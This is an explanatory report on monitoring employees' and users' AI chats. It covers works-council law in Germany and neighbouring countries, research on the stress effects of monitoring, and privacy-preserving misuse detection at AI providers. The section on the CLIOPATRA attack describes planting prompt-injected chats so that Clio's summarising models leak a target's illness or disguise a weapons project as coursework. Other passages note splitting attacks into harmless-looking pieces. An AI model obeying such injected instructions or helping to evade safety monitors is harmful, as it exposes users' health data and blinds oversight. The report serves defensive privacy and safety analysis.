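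In Germany, public authorities have staff councils instead of works councils, under separate laws. Some observers were surprised that the law on federal staff councils has no AI provisions, and have called for an amendment (Zöllner 2024, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*). This may matter less than it seems, because the monitoring rule that has helped private-sector employees most doesn't mention AI either.

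### What an agreement can't authorise

In December 2024, the EU's Court of Justice limited how far a works agreement can serve as a legal basis for processing staff data (case C-65/23).

A German company sent employee data to its parent company to test Workday, a cloud system for personnel management. A works agreement allowed the company to transfer details such as names, starting dates and work email addresses. It also sent salaries, home addresses, dates of birth, marital status and tax numbers. An employee who chaired the works council sued for damages.

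Deinert and Kittner (2026) explain in *Arbeits- und Sozialrecht* that, according to the Court, a works agreement must meet the GDPR's general requirements as well as the special ones in Article 88. The processing must still be necessary and have a legal ground, and the rules on health data and other special categories still apply. Judges must be able to review all of this in full. The works council and the employer have no discretion to lower the standard, even though they may know their workplace better than a judge does.

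When the case returned to Germany in May 2025, the Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200 for losing control of the data. It found that the transfer went further than the works agreement allowed and wasn't necessary for the test. By then the employee no longer disputed the transfers that the agreement covered, so the court didn't have to decide whether the agreement was valid.

The judgment matters most where the works council is weak or has traded privacy for something else. For example, a council might let the employer read all prompts permanently in return for a promise of no redundancies. That agreement wouldn't make the reading lawful, even if employees thought it a good bargain. An employee could still challenge it in court, and the data protection authority could act against the employer.

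The Bundesarbeitsgericht had already set a similar limit in German law in *1 ABR 46/15* (2017). The case concerned a "workload statistic" that permanently recorded, stored and evaluated employees' individual work steps throughout their working hours. The court rejected this as a serious intrusion into employees' rights, even though a works agreement set out the rules. Statistics on each employee's prompts, follow-up questions and pauses would be very similar.

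The protection an agreement gives employees is also limited. In 2023 the Federal Labour Court held that employers and works councils cannot create their own bans on evidence in court. If an agreement forbids the employer to use chat logs for dismissals and the employer uses them anyway, the works council can insist on compliance, but the judge in the dismissal case may still consider the logs.

### What happens without an agreement in Austria

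Austria's data protection authority has gone further than the Court of Justice had to, finding that an employer broke the GDPR simply by processing data without a works agreement that labour law required (as reported in CMS's *If a required works agreement is missing*, September 2026).

The employer used a personnel tool called MyHR for "360-degree feedback", in which people at different levels assess a colleague. The employer collected data about supervisors this way and gave managers access to it. The company's framework agreement on employee data didn't cover this tool. An employee complained, and the authority immediately banned the tool until the employer and the works council concluded a valid agreement.

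The authority treated section 96 of Austria's Labour Constitution Act as one of the "more specific" rules on employee data that Article 88 allows. An employer that ignored the section therefore couldn't rely on legitimate interests instead. Otherwise, an employer that failed to get an agreement could argue that its interest in security outweighed its employees' privacy and go ahead with the monitoring.

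The processing in the Austrian case therefore needed a works agreement to be lawful, but in C-65/23 having such an agreement wasn't enough.

The decision is final, but no court has reviewed it, and CMS hopes that the Court of Justice will rule on the point. A serious objection to the authority's reasoning is that the safeguards the Court of Justice required in the Hesse case must be in the rule itself, while a provision that merely requires the works council's consent sets a procedure and leaves the safeguards to negotiation. The authority could answer that a veto is itself a strong safeguard. Austria's Supreme Court has also accepted that provisions of the Act can qualify under Article 88.

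If German authorities adopted this reasoning, they could enforce section 87 with GDPR fines. Employees would gain even more than works councils, because at present a German employee whose council doesn't want a dispute can do little about the missing agreement itself. In Austria an employee can now file a free complaint with the authority, and one complaint can stop the tool for the whole company.

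### France, Italy and the Netherlands

French companies with at least 50 employees have a social and economic committee, roughly equivalent to a works council. The employer must consult it before introducing new technology or any means of monitoring staff. The committee can call in an expert, largely at the employer's expense. It normally has one month to give its opinion, or two with an expert. The employer may then go ahead even if the opinion is negative.

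The committee's main power is to delay the introduction of new tools until it has been consulted. In February 2025 the court in Nanterre, near Paris, suspended a company's new AI tools until the consultation was over. The company had described their use as a pilot phase, but the judge concluded that it had already begun to introduce the tools, because the employees concerned were working with at least some of them. An employer that gives 200 people a monitored chatbot "as a trial" while the committee is still waiting for documents would also risk a suspension.

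In Italy, the regional government of Lombardy signed an agreement only after its monitoring had begun, which was too late. Article 4 of the Workers' Statute exempts tools that employees use to do their work, and an employer could argue that a chatbot is one. The exemption probably covers the chatbot more easily than the search software connected to it. When Italy reformed the article in 2015, its labour ministry explained that a work device loses the exemption if the employer modifies it to monitor the worker, for example by adding filtering or location software.

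Dutch law is the closest to German law. Under Article 27 of the Works Councils Act, the employer needs the works council's consent for rules on systems that are aimed at, or suitable for, checking employees' attendance, behaviour or performance. The Dutch statute explicitly covers systems that are only suitable for such checks, while German courts reached the same result by interpretation. If the council refuses, the employer can ask a local court for permission, which the court can grant if the refusal is unreasonable or the employer has compelling business reasons. If the employer goes ahead without consent or permission, the works council can declare the decision void in writing within a month of learning of it.

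| Country | What the employer needs | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The works council's agreement to technology able to monitor staff | A conciliation board decides |
| Austria | The works council's consent to monitoring that affects human dignity, and to many other staff data systems | No one can override a refusal where human dignity is affected; a conciliation board can decide on most other systems |
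| Netherlands | The works council's consent to systems suitable for monitoring | A court can give permission |
| Italy | An agreement with union representatives, unless the work-tool exception applies | The labour inspectorate can give permission |
| France | The committee's opinion | The employer may go ahead |

A company that operates in all five countries can't use its German timetable in the others. It may be able to introduce the same monitoring within two months in France, but a works council in Austria could permanently block the most intrusive parts.

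### The dispute over delay

In early September 2026, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *Arbeitgeber* (2026) that German employers wanted to restrict and speed up works councils' participation in certain cases, so that they could act more freely in crises and when restructuring. They have a fair point about AI, because a provider may replace a model or change its retention rules within weeks, while appointing a conciliation board and reaching a decision can take months. Covington says conciliation proceedings often delay projects substantially.

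Some lawyers who advise employers think the courts have made the problem worse by interpreting the word "intended" too broadly. CMS's *Brennpunkt Digitalisierung und Mitbestimmung* criticised the gap between rapid digitalisation and the case law after a Hamburg court applied the Facebook reasoning to a cinema chain's Twitter account in 2018. If nearly all modern software can record what its users do, nearly all of it needs an agreement, and a council may spend as much time on a calendar app as on a system that ranks employees.

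The metalworkers' union IG Metall replied to the employers a day later, arguing that works councils protect employees' health and rights and should become stronger, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026). The German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) had already asked for new, clear rules on co-determination in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), where its chair, Yasmin Fahimi, criticised the way many companies introduce AI.

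The unions can also point out that employers cause some of the delay. If a works council first hears of a monitoring product when the contract is ready to sign, it still has to find out what the product records, who can see those records and whether anyone can turn parts of the product off. Since 2021 the German Act has treated an expert's help as necessary whenever a works council has to assess AI, so the two sides no longer need to argue about whether the council needs it.

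A more promising idea is to set standards above company level. Klengel, who directs a labour law institute at the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, writes in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that works councils do their best to reduce the risks of AI but that such standards will be indispensable in the medium term. They could help both works councils and employers. A council of seven people at a machine-tool maker can hardly examine a provider's classifiers, and its employer gains little from negotiating the same basic safeguards as hundreds of other firms. If an industry-wide agreement settled those safeguards, local talks could concentrate on what is unusual about the workplace.

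Germany's governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster to introduce AI while respecting co-determination, and expects employers and unions to develop proposals. According to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026), the union confederation and the main employers' association agreed in December on a joint position on AI's opportunities for the economy, but have so far not agreed on the role of co-determination.

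### Can urgent security measures go first?

Suppose a company discovers on a Friday evening that an intruder is using an employee's chatbot account. It can close the account, replace the access keys and block the service at once without the works council's agreement under no. 6, because none of these steps monitors staff. But it normally needs that agreement before it switches on full logging of everyone's prompts to see what else the intruder has reached.

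Urgency alone doesn't suspend co-determination in Germany. The Works Constitution Act lets an employer fill a vacancy provisionally while a dispute with the works council continues, but section 87 contains no such rule. The Federal Labour Court has left room for an exception only in emergencies, such as a fire or flood, when serious damage is imminent and the council can't be reached or can't decide in time. An attack that is destroying a hospital's systems might qualify, but a general increase in cyberattacks would not. The employer would have to limit the measure to the emergency and involve the council as soon as possible. The rule for staff councils in the federal administration is more flexible and allows provisional measures when a matter can't wait.

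Employers may also argue that the law requires them to keep their systems secure. Section 87 gives the works council no say where a statute leaves the employer no choice, but security laws usually require a result and let the employer choose the method. A duty to detect intrusions doesn't determine whether a firm must store all prompts, how long it must keep them, or who may read them, so the council can still negotiate those points.

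In 2021 Italy's Court of Cassation considered the case of an employee whose download had apparently let a virus into the network. When the employer examined the computer, it found extensive private browsing. The court accepted that an employer can make targeted "defensive" checks without a union agreement if it has a well-founded suspicion that a particular employee has done something wrong, but only on data collected after the suspicion arose. An employer therefore can't use this exception to search months of old chats.

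The Italian solution works well for a stolen account or a suspected thief, but it doesn't help an employer find misuse nobody suspects yet, such as a laboratory looking for signs of weapons work in its staff's prompts. That kind of search has to run continuously to be useful, so the laboratory can hardly call it an emergency. It can negotiate the search with the works council before buying the software, and agree at the same time on what the security team may do when the council can't be reached, such as on a Friday evening.

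## What does monitoring cost the people who are monitored?

Monitored employees are, on average, slightly more stressed and slightly less satisfied with their jobs than unmonitored ones, and they don't work noticeably better. Most of the research on monitoring concerns employers who check productivity, so it is only a rough guide to the effects of a security team searching AI prompts. The worst harm probably falls on a few people, such as union organisers or employees with an illness they haven't disclosed, and hardly shows up in an average.

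### Stress, satisfaction and performance

Researchers have studied electronic monitoring since the 1980s, often in laboratories and call centres. Two meta-analyses combine the results of many such studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covers 73 samples and 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covers 70 samples. Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

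| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| Performance | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) |
| Feeling that privacy has been invaded | Not studied | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | Not reported |

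A correlation of 0.11 is small. Suppose an employer monitors half its staff and stress follows a bell curve. A randomly chosen monitored employee would then be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. But the effect varies a lot between workplaces. In the data from Siegel and colleagues, the true effect on stress had a standard deviation of 0.18 between studies, larger than the average effect.

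Ravid's team published a larger version of their analysis in 2022, with 94 samples and 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and again found that it is associated with more stress. A later review, *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (König, 2024), reached much the same view and suggested that the effects may look small because monitoring helps and harms people in ways that partly cancel out. Some individual studies are more favourable to monitoring. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025) used data collected from 223 employees in China at two points in time, and found better performance with both developmental and preventive monitoring.

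It is less certain that monitoring causes the stress. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation between monitoring and stress of 0.16 in field studies but 0.00 in laboratory studies. Laboratory researchers can assign monitoring at random, whereas most field studies compare people whose jobs may already differ, and employers may monitor stressful jobs more. California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* reports a survey in which 56% of monitored workers feel stressed at work, against 40% of unmonitored ones, and the same doubt applies to that difference. But a student who puts pegs in a box for five minutes has no job to lose, so the laboratory studies probably miss much of what makes monitoring stressful.

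None of this research covers employers reading ChatGPT prompts. Siegel and colleagues finished their search for studies in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and half of the studies they reviewed date from 2009 or earlier.

### Monitoring for security alone

Neither meta-analysis has a separate category for security monitoring. Siegel and colleagues used only three categories: monitoring to develop staff, monitoring to maintain performance, and monitoring without a stated purpose. Ravid and colleagues had a category for administrative and safety purposes, which included protecting employees and organisations from harm, but they grouped loss prevention with performance appraisal. A search for leaked customer lists could fit either of those two groups.

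The correlation with stress was 0.16 for administrative and safety monitoring, almost the same as for performance monitoring (0.15). Ravid and colleagues write that monitoring was significantly related to stress whatever its purpose, but the 0.16 comes from only four samples with 538 people, and its interval includes zero (−0.04 to 0.37). Employees' attitudes differed more clearly, with a correlation of 0.05 for administrative and safety monitoring and −0.20 for performance monitoring. Staff may therefore resent security checks less, even if they find them about as stressful.

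Security checks may also be less stressful because employees rarely hear the results. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring correlated with stress at 0.27 when the system gave people feedback and at −0.02 when it didn't. A silent scan for passwords is closer to the second case. However, Ravid and colleagues consider monitoring private thoughts and feelings, including the content of personal emails, the most invasive kind, and a scan that covers a chat about a diagnosis comes close to that.

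*Digital Surveillance*, a September 2025 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, drew on 122 studies and interviews with 11 organisations. Of the 38 studies on mental health, eight found that constant surveillance harmed it and six found that a lack of transparency did. Two found that workers felt safer when their employer monitored for safety. The people GAO interviewed mentioned workplace violence and staff working alone in remote places, but searching workers' AI prompts does little to reassure them about either.

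Employees also care about who sees the data. *Article published* (University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, 2025) describes a study in which 886 people responded to scenarios about monitoring at work. They expressed more concern about privacy and more anxiety about being judged when managers had access to the data. People may react differently in a real job, but the result supports denying line managers access to security logs.

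A strong works council may not make monitoring less stressful. Siegel, König and Jörg, in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, surveyed blue-collar workers at 29 organisations in Germany and found that more monitoring went with more stress. They found no sign that an influential works council, a supervisor who consults staff or a supportive purpose for the monitoring weakened this link. With only 29 organisations, though, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

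### What people tell chatbots

People often put more into their prompts than they need to, which means monitoring exposes more about them. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, took 315 messages from two collections of real chatbot conversations and searched for the version of each that revealed least while still producing an equally useful answer. With GPT-5, they could delete 85.7% of the personal details and make another 8.6% vaguer, while the remaining 5.7% had to stay as written.

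Zhou and colleagues studied messages that people actually typed, which makes their evidence stronger than a survey. But they chose messages with at least three personal details, so their results don't show how often people disclose such details. Another AI model judged whether the answers were still good enough after the researchers deleted details. The smallest model they tested needed far more of the details than the others, so the researchers could delete only 19.3%.

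Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which many users shared details because they thought this would improve the answer. People also underestimated what a model could infer from their text. They often tried to protect themselves by paraphrasing, but this didn't work well.

It is harder to establish who users think will read their chats. The woman in Florida who called Claude her "diary" apparently wasn't expecting a reviewer, but she is one person. Chatbot design can add to the confusion, because few people would think of rating a reply as permission to store the conversation for years. Mireshghallah and Li point out that, as of September 2025, a user who clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on one of Claude's replies allowed Anthropic to keep the conversation for up to ten years, even after opting out of training.

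At work, the prompts also contain a lot of existing text. According to OpenAI figures reproduced by the DGB, writing made up 40% of work-related ChatGPT use between May 2024 and June 2025, and two-thirds of that writing involved revising text the user already had. Much of that text presumably came from colleagues and customers, or was about them.

None of these studies tests whether employees ask different questions once they know that someone may read them. Researchers could test this well by telling a random half of a workforce about the monitoring, leaving the monitoring unchanged, and comparing the topics the two groups raised, although keeping the other half uninformed would raise legal and ethical problems. Without such a test, a chilling effect on chatbot use is plausible but unproven. Employers would also struggle to notice the effect in their own logs, because a manager might conclude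 that harassment had fallen when staff had only stopped asking about it.

### How a security log becomes a performance record

An employer that logs prompts to catch leaks also acquires a record of who uses AI, how often and for what. Purpose limitation restricts what a European employer may do with that record, but doesn't remove the temptation to use it for other things. Seven of the 11 organisations GAO interviewed said employers could use surveillance tools for purposes they weren't designed for. Trade association representatives said most of the tools were built for safety and security and could measure productivity poorly. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, has warned that everyday digital tools can now capture huge amounts of data about employees, according to People Matters' *AI surveillance at work raising new mental health risks, warns ILO study*.

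Some employers now want to judge staff partly on their use of AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo telling staff that the company would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews. Two months later, Business Insider reported that a Microsoft executive had asked managers to consider staff's use of internal AI tools when assessing them. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Accenture was tracking some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools and expected regular use from anyone seeking promotion to a leadership role. Security logs routinely record log-in times, though these accounts don't show that any of the companies took its figures from such a log.

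Employees can easily inflate a count of log-ins. GAO's *Why do I feel somebody's watching me?* describes monitored workers who jiggled a mouse to meet arbitrary targets, and an employee judged on AI use could similarly send pointless prompts. A nurse who keeps patient files out of the chatbot would look like a reluctant user. All 11 of GAO's interviewees thought employers could misread productivity data, such as by overlooking time spent reading, thinking or helping colleagues.

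Usage targets also take away an employee's simplest protection, which is not using the tool. If the employer rewards frequent use and keeps every prompt, staff have to add to their own monitoring record to get a good review. In the meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues, the correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.25 where people had performance targets and −0.08 where they didn't, although the intervals overlap.

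The DGB, the German union confederation, wants a law that would generally prohibit checks on employees' performance and behaviour, especially secret checks and those without a specific cause. The law would also bar employers from using unlawfully processed data against staff, which would change the current position in German courts. The DGB also wants to ban AI forecasts of how individuals or groups will perform, and to protect employees from disciplinary action over how they handle an AI system's recommendations.

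Surveys reported by the DGB suggest that many workers already feel more closely monitored. The metalworkers' union IG Metall surveyed works councils, and 32% reported more outside control and surveillance as a result of AI, though 73% also said AI made work easier. In a survey by the services union ver.di, 52.6% of more than 13,000 respondents in information and communications technology reported an increase in the "transparency and surveillance" of their work. Both surveys measure perceptions, and the unions that ran them are not neutral on the issue.

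Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Canada, objects in HRD's *Is it worth it?* that employers who use monitoring systems often hand management tools, and sometimes management decisions, to outside companies. An employee who disputes a low score may then find that the manager can't explain it either.

### Organisers, whistleblowers and people with private problems

A small average rise in stress doesn't measure the harm to an employee who could lose a job over one prompt, such as either of the two colleagues who use the company chatbot to draft an invitation to a union meeting. EPIC's *Who's Got the Power* (2026), a white paper by a US privacy group, argues that many employers respond to organising with surveillance technology, automated management and large stores of worker data. According to a 2024 GAO summary, some people who sent comments on workplace surveillance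 to the White House's science policy office in 2023 also warned that employers may use the data to detect and deter union activity. A chat log would be unusually useful for this because it could reveal a campaign's demands, timing and members before the campaign became public.

US law prohibits private employers from spying on union activity, and the National Labor Relations Board investigates complaints. But officials told GAO that federal agencies don't track which claims involve digital surveillance, so their complaint figures can't show how common the problem is. Several agencies have also withdrawn their guidance on workplace surveillance or are reassessing whether it fits the current administration's priorities.

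Monitoring may expose whistleblowers even before they report anything. Suppose an accountant pastes some invoices into the company chatbot and asks whether they look fraudulent and how to report them. A filter for financial data may flag the prompt, and the alert may reach the manager who approved the invoices. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive bans retaliation against people who report certain breaches of EU law and requires their identity to be kept confidential, but the accountant hasn't reported anything yet. If the company dismisses the accountant for breaking its AI policy, the accountant will find it hard to prove that the real reason was the question about fraud.

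An employee who asks a monitored AI tool about a pregnancy, a diagnosis or an unfair dismissal loses control over when the employer finds out. GAO's interviewees said some workers with disabilities may already be afraid to ask for the adjustments they need. A manager who learns of an illness from a log might pass the employee over for a demanding project, even with kind intentions, and the employee wouldn't know why. Staff can avoid this by asking elsewhere, but those who can't afford a lawyer or don't have a private device to hand have fewer alternatives.

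### When a log protects people

A log can also protect employees. If an intruder uses a stolen password to copy a customer list through an employee's chatbot account, the recorded device and IP address may show that the employee didn't do it. Without that record, the employer might suspect everyone with access and search all their laptops. This metadata will often be enough to clear someone, so the argument for keeping the text of every chat is weaker. The log also protects accused employees only if they can see the relevant records. Otherwise, an employer could quote three damaging lines against them and withhold the rest of the conversation.

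Tools that nobody monitors put other people's data at risk. Mireshghallah and Li mention that Samsung employees leaked the company's proprietary data through ChatGPT. Employees can leak a customer's address or a colleague's sick note the same way, without giving that person a choice. Many employees in Germany rely on AI tools their employer never introduced, according to a federal agency's 2024 survey of about 9,800 employees. Among those whose AI use had grown, only 48.6% said their employer had officially introduced the application they used most, the DGB reports.

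Monitoring company accounts can reduce leaks through those accounts, but heavy monitoring may drive staff to private ones. Monitoring has a small positive correlation with counterproductive behaviour, which fits this concern, since some employees may respond to distrust by breaking rules. A simpler explanation would be that employers monitor more where staff already misbehave. An employer can get some idea of which is happening by checking whether traffic to outside chatbots rises after monitoring starts, using network totals that don't identify anyone.

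## Can misuse be found without exposing ordinary conversations?

Providers can hide most ordinary conversations from their staff and still find a lot of misuse, but no single technique does this equally well for all three detection tasks: blocking a dangerous answer, recognising a project spread over time, and reconstructing an attack afterwards. Systems that report only patterns across many users can expose a large network of accounts, but they tend to miss a single careful user. Following that user over several weeks requires some record of individual users. The other designs differ mainly in what that record contains and who can open it.

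### Clio: summaries instead of conversations

Anthropic built Clio, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, to study how people use Claude without its researchers reading their conversations. According to Tamkin and colleagues, a small language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants or which language they are writing in. For the email about a diagnosis, the answer might be "help wording a message to a manager about a health problem".

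Another program turns each of these descriptions into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then uses the numbers to sort the descriptions into clusters. A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each cluster and writes a title and a short summary. Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that an analyst can browse from broad subjects to narrow ones.

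Clio has four privacy safeguards. The small model has instructions to leave out private details, and so does the larger one. Clio drops any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few accounts. Another model then checks the finished summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages whose subjects they already knew. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20. Its accuracy was 84% on a similar set of chats about harmful subjects. Reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with Clio's descriptions and judged 96% of the descriptions accurate.

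To test privacy, the researchers used a language model to check a sample of 5,000 conversations for identifying information. About 10% of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person or a small group. This fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and the model detected no such details in the final cluster summaries. The model had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but the private information in those examples was mostly obvious, such as names, addresses and financial details.

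Besides the spam network, Clio uncovered many accounts using an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play, and several reselling access to Claude. It also helped Anthropic find harmless subjects that its classifiers often flagged by mistake, including CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Correcting such mistakes also protects privacy, because reviewers see fewer innocent people's conversations.

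However, the privacy results don't apply to the version of Clio that Anthropic uses to catch abuse. That version has no minimum cluster size and no final privacy check, and Anthropic can link its results to accounts. If a cluster looks suspicious, a few authorised employees can open flagged conversations. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone based on a cluster alone. If summaries from research runs reveal misuse, Anthropic passes those to its safety team too.

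The published results exclude business customers. For safety investigations, Anthropic also runs Clio on some API traffic, excluding trusted organisations with zero data retention. A safety investigation could therefore include an employee's questions to a company helpdesk built on Claude, even though the published results would not.

Clio reduces how much of users' conversations people read, but the provider still keeps just as much data. It also runs after the model has answered, so it can't block the answer. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

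### The CLIOPATRA attack

Clio's safeguards depend on language models following instructions, and an attacker can give those models instructions too. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who wants to find out what illness a particular person has. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, and also knows which models Clio uses. They can read the published summaries, open some accounts and plant conversations.

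Each planted chat mentions the same age, gender and symptom as the target's chat, so Clio is likely to put them in the same cluster. It also contains instructions for Clio's small model to copy the text unchanged and for the larger one to name the disease that appears in the cluster. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker plants 49 chats. If the target's chat joins them, the cluster is just large enough for Clio to publish. Otherwise Clio drops it. A published cluster therefore confirms that the target's chat is in it, even though the minimum size is supposed to hide the target.

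The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, using 1,000 public chats and 100 invented medical ones as targets. With Claude models, the attack found the right disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for a guess based only on what the attacker already knew. A more cautious version of the attack gave no answer when it would otherwise have had to guess. With Claude models, this version answered in 17% of cases and was always right. The paper's headline figure of 65% is how often it answered when Clio used Qwen models, and about 98% of those answers were right.

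The attack became much weaker as the number of chats grew. When Clio used Claude models, the attack still revealed the disease of 2% of the targets with 100,000 chats and an attacker who knew five symptoms.

Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's final privacy check on 163 summaries that had revealed a person's disease, and it rejected none of them. It gave more than half of them the best possible privacy rating, partly because they contained no names and because age and gender are common demographic details. But together, those details can be enough for someone who already knows the person to identify them.

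Anthropic had an audit done before publishing data from three outside studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. But the auditors worked from finished summaries, so they didn't test what happens when someone plants conversations before the summaries are written.

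Anthropic considers it possible but extremely difficult to plant chats in the sample. It publishes the sample's dates only after a study, the planted chats would have to be selected at random, and its staff read every summary before release. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details in advance.

Random sampling looks like the best of these defences. If Anthropic drew 250,000 conversations at random from 100 million, each would have a one in 400 chance of being sampled. The attacker would have to plant about 20,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, which a well-organised group could do. But planting more chats would not raise the target's own chat's chance of being sampled above one in 400.

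The technique may be a bigger problem for detecting misuse. In one version, the researchers made Clio describe the cluster as a request for a paper about COVID-19, so that the summary looked innocent. Someone planning an attack could try the same method to have a weapons project summarised as coursework. Safety staff who rely on summaries should therefore check some of the conversations behind clusters that look harmless, even though this exposes a few more innocent users.

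### Why differential privacy hides a lone attacker

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one record. McMurray and Tirmazi (2025), in *Whistledown*, give the standard definition. Take two collections of data, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A randomised analysis M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

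P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is small, the results look almost the same whether or not the record is included.

In *Urania* (2025), Liu, Cohen and colleagues built a system at Google that applies this to Clio's method. It adds random noise when it forms the clusters. According to *SHIP* (2026), it then counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to those counts, and selects the keywords with the highest noisy counts. A language model uses these keywords to write the cluster's description. A disease mentioned in only one chat therefore has little influence on the result. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), researchers used Urania to study requests to Google's image generator, Nano Banana, without looking at individual conversations.

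Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With Claude models, the attacker's confident answers went from 100% correct to 65% at ε = 50 and 48% at ε = 25. Both settings give very weak guarantees. At ε = 25, the formula allows a result to be about 72 billion times as likely with a person's chat as without it, so the attacker's mistakes came from the noise and not from any meaningful guarantee. With Qwen models at ε = 50, the attacker was still right every time.

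Stronger settings protect individuals better, but the same protection covers someone planning an attack. Suppose a provider wants an alarm that goes off if the data contain one particular dangerous conversation. The formula also limits the alarm:

chance of an alarm with the conversation ≤ e^ε × chance of an alarm without it

If ε is 1 and the provider accepts one false alarm in 1,000 runs, the alarm can go off in at most about 2.7 of 1,000 runs when the conversation is present. A better classifier can't raise this limit, which applies however the system calculates the result.

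For a group of k conversations, the factor becomes e^(kε), which grows very quickly, so a network of several hundred accounts can still stand out. The same arithmetic weakens protection for ordinary people who use a chatbot a lot, because Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation and someone may discuss the same illness in thirty. Differential privacy works well for publishing statistics about AI use and noticing large trends in misuse, but a provider can't use it to find one dangerous person.

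### Keeping only what the live check flags

A provider can run a classifier on every exchange while the model answers, store the exchanges it flags, and delete the rest almost immediately. Live detection works as well as it would if everything were stored, and staff, hackers and courts cannot obtain the ordinary conversations later.

The privacy this gives depends on which check triggers storage, as the earlier calculation showed. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its safeguards could block requests about cyber attacks, biology and chemistry and pass them to another model, Opus 4.8. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's statement that this happened in under 5% of sessions. If a provider stored all such sessions without waiting for a second check, it could keep almost one in 20 sessions, nearly all from people with no bad intentions.

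Flagging works least well when someone divides a project into harmless-looking pieces, as in the espionage campaign of 2025, because few of the exchanges may trigger a flag. The provider can partly make up for this by keeping an account's later conversations for a limited time after the first confirmed flag. That would record the rest of a campaign but not its beginning, so the provider might never learn which organisations the attackers had already broken into.

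This design suits biology better than cyber security because a request for help making a virus more transmissible often looks dangerous on its own, while a request for help scanning a network usually doesn't. For example, Anthropic's live classifier blocked a chikungunya grant application.

### Keeping safety scores without the text

A provider can keep a little information about every conversation instead of keeping a few in full. After each exchange it stores the classifier's scores, the time and an account code, and deletes the text. It then adds up the scores for each account and looks more closely at accounts whose total is unusually high.

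Suppose a classifier flags 1% of a harmless user's conversations and 10% of an attacker's, because the attacker disguises most requests. A single flag is then weak evidence of misuse. Over 100 conversations, the harmless user averages one flag and the attacker averages ten. If the provider investigates everyone with at least six flags, it finds about 94% of such attackers and wrongly selects about one harmless user in 2,000, which would be about 50,000 people among 100 million users.

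The classifier's mistakes would also fall repeatedly on the same people. A virologist might trigger it in most conversations and reach six flags within a week. The provider could compare people with others in the same field, but it would need to know more about them.

Research on a different kind of harm provides some evidence for adding up scores. Akpinar and colleagues scored chatbot replies for behaviours that might make users emotionally dependent. In a set of long conversations, they found that these behaviours occurred together and continued from one reply to the next far more often than expected by chance, so a series of scores can show a pattern that a single score misses. The method may work less well for detecting misuse, because attackers, unlike chatbots, try to keep their scores low.

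Once the text is gone, a reviewer can't check whether an alarming question was about a novel, and the user can't prove that it was. The provider can't run a better classifier on old conversations later, or use the scores to work out whom an attacker harmed. A high total is therefore a reason to start storing an account's text for a while, but not enough to ban or report the user.

A provider could keep the numbers that the model computes from the text, instead of the text itself, and a new classifier could use those. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) warns that such numbers can sometimes be decoded back into the original words. Simple scores are safer, though they still hint at the subject.

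With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer still has the text and can use it to show that an alert was wrong.

### Logs that two parties must unlock

A provider investigating misuse may need to read a conversation, but it doesn't need the power to open it alone. In a two-party design, the provider replaces the account name with a code, encrypts the conversation, and shares control of the key with a separate body. If automated monitoring raises an alert, an investigator must give the separate body a reason for access. If both agree, they open one account for a fixed period. A log records what they read, and neither party can change the log. They look up the user's name only if the text still seems dangerous after they have read it.

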